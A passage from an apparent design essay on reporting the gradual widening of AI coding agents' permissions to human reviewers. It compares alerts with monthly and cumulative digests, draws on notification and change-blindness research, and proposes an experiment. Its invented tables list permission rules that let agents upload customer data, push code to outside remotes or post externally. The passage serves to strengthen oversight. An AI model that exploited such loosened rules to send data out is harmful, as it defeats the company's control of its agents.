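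If the company sent separate alerts for the Python rule in February, the narrower deny rule for `git push` in March and the posting tool in April, the reader could find a good reason to accept each one. A reader who sees all three in a digest on 1 May is more likely to notice that agents have gained three ways to send data out of the company. A digest also interrupts people less than three separate alerts do. It can merge repeats too, which matters because clinicians in the study by Ancker and colleagues accepted fewer reminders when many were repeats.

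However, the digest of 1 May reaches the reader almost three months after the Python rule took effect. The reader may also overlook the posting tool among 30 harmless changes, whereas an alert would have shown it alone. If the digest ends with a single "approve" button, a reader who accepts the harmless changes also accepts the posting tool. The record will then show that a person approved it, which makes the widening harder to challenge later.

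### Daily reports on phone permissions

*Your Location has been Shared 5,398 Times!* (Almuhimedi, Schaub and colleagues, 2015) tested something close to a permission digest. The researchers followed 23 people on their own Android phones for 22 days. In the first week, they only recorded which data the apps read. They then gave participants a permission manager, a screen for switching off each app's access to location, contacts and other data. In the last eight days, they also sent each participant one report a day about location, contacts, the calendar or call logs. Each report gave the number of apps that had read the data, the total number of times they had read it, and three of the apps, chosen at random, as examples.

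When participants had only the permission manager, 15 of them restricted 272 permissions, but the share who used it fell from 39% on the tenth day to below 10% within days. After the reports began, 16 participants restricted another 122 permissions, and they made 95 of those changes within ten minutes of opening the manager from a report. Five of the 16 had restricted nothing the week before. The reports therefore seem to have made people look again at permissions they had left alone, which is what a company would want a digest of old approval rules to do.

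The study had no control group, so some participants might have returned to the manager anyway, though their declining interest makes this less likely. A bigger problem is that nobody established which permissions were excessive. The study measured whether people acted on a report, so someone who restricted permissions at random would count too. Mistakes also had little consequence, because participants who broke an app could restore its access at once.

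Most individual reports had no immediate effect. Participants opened the permission manager after 53 of 125 reports, chose to keep sharing after 31 and ignored 41. Only 17 reports (14%) led directly to a restriction. Carnegie Mellon University, where most of the researchers worked, announced that people who learn how often apps share their data "rapidly act to limit further sharing". This accurately describes the 14 participants who restricted something in direct response to a report, but not the typical response.

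Some choices to keep sharing weren't decisions about privacy. One participant said she pressed the button because she was at work and had no time, and that she would normally have changed the setting. A company that treats every closed digest as consent would mistake rushed responses like hers for approval. It is better to record "keep" only when a reader has chosen it for a particular rule, and to mark all other rules as unreviewed.

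The study doesn't establish whether cumulative figures prompt participants to open the manager more often than recent figures do, because the cumulative report always came first. The first report on each kind of data covered the 14 to 18 days since the study began, and the second covered the four days since the first. Participants opened the manager after 23 of 41 first reports (56%) and 11 of 41 second reports (27%). They may have responded less to the second because it repeated the subject, because its numbers were smaller, or because they had already changed their settings. Almuhimedi and colleagues think repetition is the likely reason. Giving half the participants the reports in the opposite order would have helped to separate these explanations.

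Large numbers attracted attention. Participants were more likely to open the manager when apps had read their data more often, and all eight people interviewed afterwards mentioned the counts. This favours a cumulative digest, but a cumulative count can alarm people for no reason. For example, the hypothetical company's agents make 450,000 automatic approvals in nine months even if nobody widens a permission. Showing the deviation rate beside its January value is less dramatic but much more informative.

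Two smaller results are relevant to the layout of a digest. Participants opened the detailed list of apps after only 26 of the 125 reports, so a company shouldn't put its most serious finding behind a link. Also, 68% of the restrictions participants made after reports concerned a different kind of data from the one in the report. The manager displayed all of an app's permissions together, which probably encouraged people to restrict more than they had planned. A digest entry about the Python rule could likewise link to the full list of what that developer's agents may do.

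### Batched phone notifications

*Batching smartphone notifications can improve well-being* (Fitz, Kushlev and colleagues, 2019) tested whether batches reduce interruptions. The researchers randomly assigned 237 smartphone owners in India to receive notifications as usual, in hourly batches, in three batches a day, or not at all. The treatment lasted two weeks, and participants answered a survey every evening.

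People who received their notifications in three batches a day reported better concentration, less stress and a better mood than those who received them as usual. They also unlocked their phones about a third less often, although the difference among the four groups narrowly missed statistical significance. Hourly batches made people feel less interrupted but had almost no other effect. If the same holds at work, a company that replaces alerts with an hourly digest will gain little.

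None of this is evidence that a digest improves detection. Fitz and colleagues asked people how attentive they felt, but did not test whether they noticed or understood an important message. *Batching Notifications Can Improve Attention, Well-Being, and Productivity*, a post about the study, acknowledges that the study collected no objective measures of learning or memory. A calmer reviewer may read more carefully, or may feel less urgency about an upload of customer data.

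Participants who received notifications in three batches a day had a stronger sense of missing important ones, rating it 3.6 on a seven-point scale, compared with 2.7 for those with normal delivery. The study can't show whether they missed anything, and they could open an app at any time to check. The results cover only people who completed at least three-quarters of the surveys. Another 108 did not, though dropout was about equally common with and without the treatment.

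### Whether people miss slow changes

The argument for a cumulative digest depends on people overlooking gradual changes that they would notice if they happened all at once. Research on vision makes this plausible. *Detecting Unidentified Changes* explains that people usually notice a change in a scene because it causes a brief visual disturbance that draws their attention to it. If a blink or a flash masks the disturbance, they can miss even a large change, a failure known as change blindness. A slow enough change causes little or no disturbance.

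*A novel, semi-automatic procedure for generating slow change blindness stimuli* (2024) describes experiments with videos that contained both slow and quick changes, and calls the quick ones easier to detect. The researchers considered whether the quick changes had distracted people from the slow ones, but found no relationship between the number of quick changes in a video and how often people reported the slow one. With only 11 videos, they could have detected only a strong relationship. They also suggest that viewers may start to search specifically for quick changes. If permission reviewers do the same, frequent alerts about single rules could lead them to look for large changes and ignore the total widening.

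The design of a digest should depend on why people miss slow changes. *Memory representations during slow change blindness* (2024) notes that researchers disagree about how much of an earlier scene people remember as it slowly changes. If reviewers forget the January rules, a digest can help by printing them beside the current ones. If they remember both versions but don't compare them, the digest has to spell out the difference. A company can easily include both the January rules and a description of what changed.

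People may also miss a change because they don't know to look for one. *Demystifying visual awareness* (2020) discusses an experiment in which viewers watched a film of two women talking at a table. Between shots, one woman's scarf disappeared and the plates changed. The paper suggests that viewers who don't expect such errors take in the general scene instead of the details that would reveal them. A digest headed "September permissions" encourages the same kind of reading, whereas the question "Which of these would the January policy have blocked?" gives the reader a specific task.

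In these experiments, people watch a screen, while a permission reviewer reads text over several months and can look up the old rules. Each new rule is also a sudden change that a program can flag the same day, and only the combined effect of many rules and approvals is gradual. The vision research is therefore a reason to test a cumulative digest, but we can't use it to predict how much the digest would help.

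*When misconduct goes unnoticed* (Gino and Bazerman, 2009) reported an experiment much closer to an audit. In it, 76 people approved or rejected estimates of the money in jars of pennies, each of which held about $10. For half of them, the estimates rose by about 40 cents a round until they reached $14. For the others, the estimates stayed near $10 for ten rounds and then jumped to $14. Approvers earned money for each estimate they accepted, but risked a penalty if a random check found it too high. In the last six rounds, when both groups saw the same inflated estimates, people approved 52% of them after the slow rise and 24% after the jump.

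No one can rely on this paper, which would otherwise be the best evidence that gradual change escapes reviewers. *When Misconduct Goes Unnoticed*, a Many Co-Authors page on the origin of the paper's data, records that Gino was involved in collecting the data for all four experiments and that Bazerman never had the raw data. *The Fraudulent Science of Success*, an article in The Atlantic, reports that an internal Harvard investigation found that Gino had committed research misconduct in four papers, which she has denied.

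The failed replication is a stronger reason to set the penny result aside than the problems in other papers, which don't prove that the penny data are false. In February 2025, Bazerman wrote on Many Co-Authors that he had taken part in a direct replication of a representative experiment from the paper. He said it had not confirmed the original results and that he no longer stood by the paper's claims. Whether people notice sudden changes better than slow ones is still an open question, so the 52% and 24% shouldn't be cited as support for a digest.

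### Two digests for the same month

By September, the hypothetical company's deviation rate has risen from 1% to 3%. Suppose that reviewers read 5,000 random approvals from January and have read 1,200 every month since, and that they recognise every violation. The company could report the September results in either of these ways:

| | Monthly digest | Cumulative digest |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | August | January, under the agreed policy |
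| Out of policy in the earlier sample | 33 of 1,200 (2.75%) | 50 of 5,000 (1%) |
| Out of policy in September's sample | 36 of 1,200 (3%) | 36 of 1,200 (3%) |
| Estimated rise | 0.25 points | 2 points |
| 95% confidence interval for the rise | −1.1 to 1.6 points | 1 to 3 points |
| Changes listed | `Bash(npm run lint)` and `Bash(make docs)`, both new in September | The broadest changes since 1 January, with approvals for each |

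Someone who reads only the monthly digest would probably conclude that nothing important has happened. Both new rules are narrow, and the confidence interval includes zero, so the deviation rate may not have risen since August. The 3% might worry a careful reader, but the digest doesn't show where it came from. Without the confidence interval, a reader might mistake the 0.25 points for a measured increase, although the sample is too small to measure one.

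The cumulative digest supports a much stronger conclusion, namely that the rate has risen by roughly one to three percentage points since January. It continues with a list of changes, and in this invented example the list also explains all 36 violations in the sample:

| Change | What it lets agents do | Example of an out-of-policy approval | Violations in September's sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| February: a developer adds `Bash(python:*)` | Run any Python program in Manual mode | A script uploads a customer list | 9 |
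| March: the deny rule shrinks to `Bash(git push origin *)` | Push code to destinations not called `origin` | `git push https://example.com/copy main` | 4 |
| April: an old wildcard covers a new tool | Post to outside websites | A post includes a customer's name | 6 |
| August: auto mode becomes the default | Run any command that the classifier accepts | An agent installs an undeclared package | 5 |
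| No change: permissions from before 1 January | Various | An agent installs an undeclared package | 12 |

A reader can see from this table that three of the four changes let data leave the company, and can decide which to reverse. A third of the violations, shown in the last row, come from permissions that were already too wide in January, so reversing every later change would still leave the company with a deviation rate of about 1%.

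The reader should be careful with the order of the rows because the counts are small, and the nine violations under the Python rule and the five under the new default could easily come from equally large problems. The examples can also mislead. If all of them are violations, a reader may think that agents use the Python rule mainly to upload customer data. The digest should include the number of sampled Python approvals that were proper, and someone should choose the examples at random, as Almuhimedi and colleagues did with their apps. The company can add the most damaging approval separately and label it as such.

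Unlike the monthly digest, a cumulative one repeats itself. The same four changes will appear again in October, and by December the reader may skip them. Almuhimedi and colleagues suggest leaving out apps that a user has already said are acceptable. That works for a phone, but doing the same here would turn the company's fixed baseline into a moving one. The digest could instead reduce each accepted rule to one line and show it in full again when it covers a new tool or produces a new kind of approval.

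To discourage careless approval, a company could also require a separate decision for each broad rule, so that a reader can't accept the posting tool along with 30 harmless changes. This is more promising than having the reader sign an honesty statement before starting. The best-known support for signing first was a 2012 paper that has since been retracted. FORRT's *Signing at the beginning makes ethics salient and decreases dishonest self-reports*, an entry in a database of replications, lists one attempt to repeat the result, which failed.

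### An experiment to compare alerts and digests

A company could compare the formats by showing the same widening to three groups of reviewers. One group would receive an alert after each change, another a digest of each month's changes, and the last a digest of all changes since January. Participants should be people who review permissions in their jobs. Every group should have access to the same settings history and log, and should see the same example approvals. Otherwise, a good result for the cumulative digest might come from the examples instead of the fixed baseline. The alert group would also need the monthly deviation rate, sent as a separate message.

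The experiment has to be spread out, because reviewers who did it in a single afternoon would still remember the January rules when they read December's. If a simulated month lasted three working days, a year would take about seven weeks, and participants would do their ordinary work between reviews. Seven weeks is still much shorter than a year, so the results would probably underestimate forgetting.

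Each participant would supervise two invented companies, and a coin toss would decide for each company whether its permissions widened. In a widening company, the deviation rate would rise by 0.25 percentage points a month. In a stable company, the rules would change just as often, but the rate would stay at 1%. A participant could report at any time that a company's permissions had outgrown its policy. The report would count as a detection only if it named at least two of the changes responsible, since someone who was merely suspicious could be right by luck.

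Detection rates are interpretable only alongside the rate of false alarms, which are reports about stable companies. Suppose readers of the cumulative digest report 60% of the widening companies and 50% of the stable ones, while readers of alerts report 45% and 10%. The digest readers detect more widening, but mostly because they have become more suspicious, and they can barely distinguish widening companies from stable ones.

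Delay is harder to compare because some participants will never notice the widening. A fairer measure than average delay is the share of each group that has reported the widening by the end of each month. An average over only those who noticed would make a format that helped a few people very early look better than one that helped nearly everyone a little later. The researchers can then measure the harm from delay by counting the extra out-of-policy approvals made before a report. There are 1,250 by the end of the fourth month after January and 4,500 by the end of the eighth.

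The experiment would need about 375 reviewers. If 30% of one group and 50% of another detect the widening, a two-sided version of the formula from Hickey and colleagues, adjusted for three comparisons between groups, requires about 125 widening companies per format. There are three formats, and each reviewer supervises two companies, half of which widen. The researchers should also record how long reviewers spend reading. If the cumulative digest works only because it takes twice as long to read, the company could get the same benefit by giving reviewers more time with the monthly one.

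With more participants, the researchers could also test the claim about gradual change. At some companies, permissions would jump to the same final level in one step halfway through the year. The researchers would then compare how many reviewers in each group noticed the excess within three months after permissions reached that level. Every author should have a copy of the raw data from the start, which Bazerman did not have for the penny experiments.
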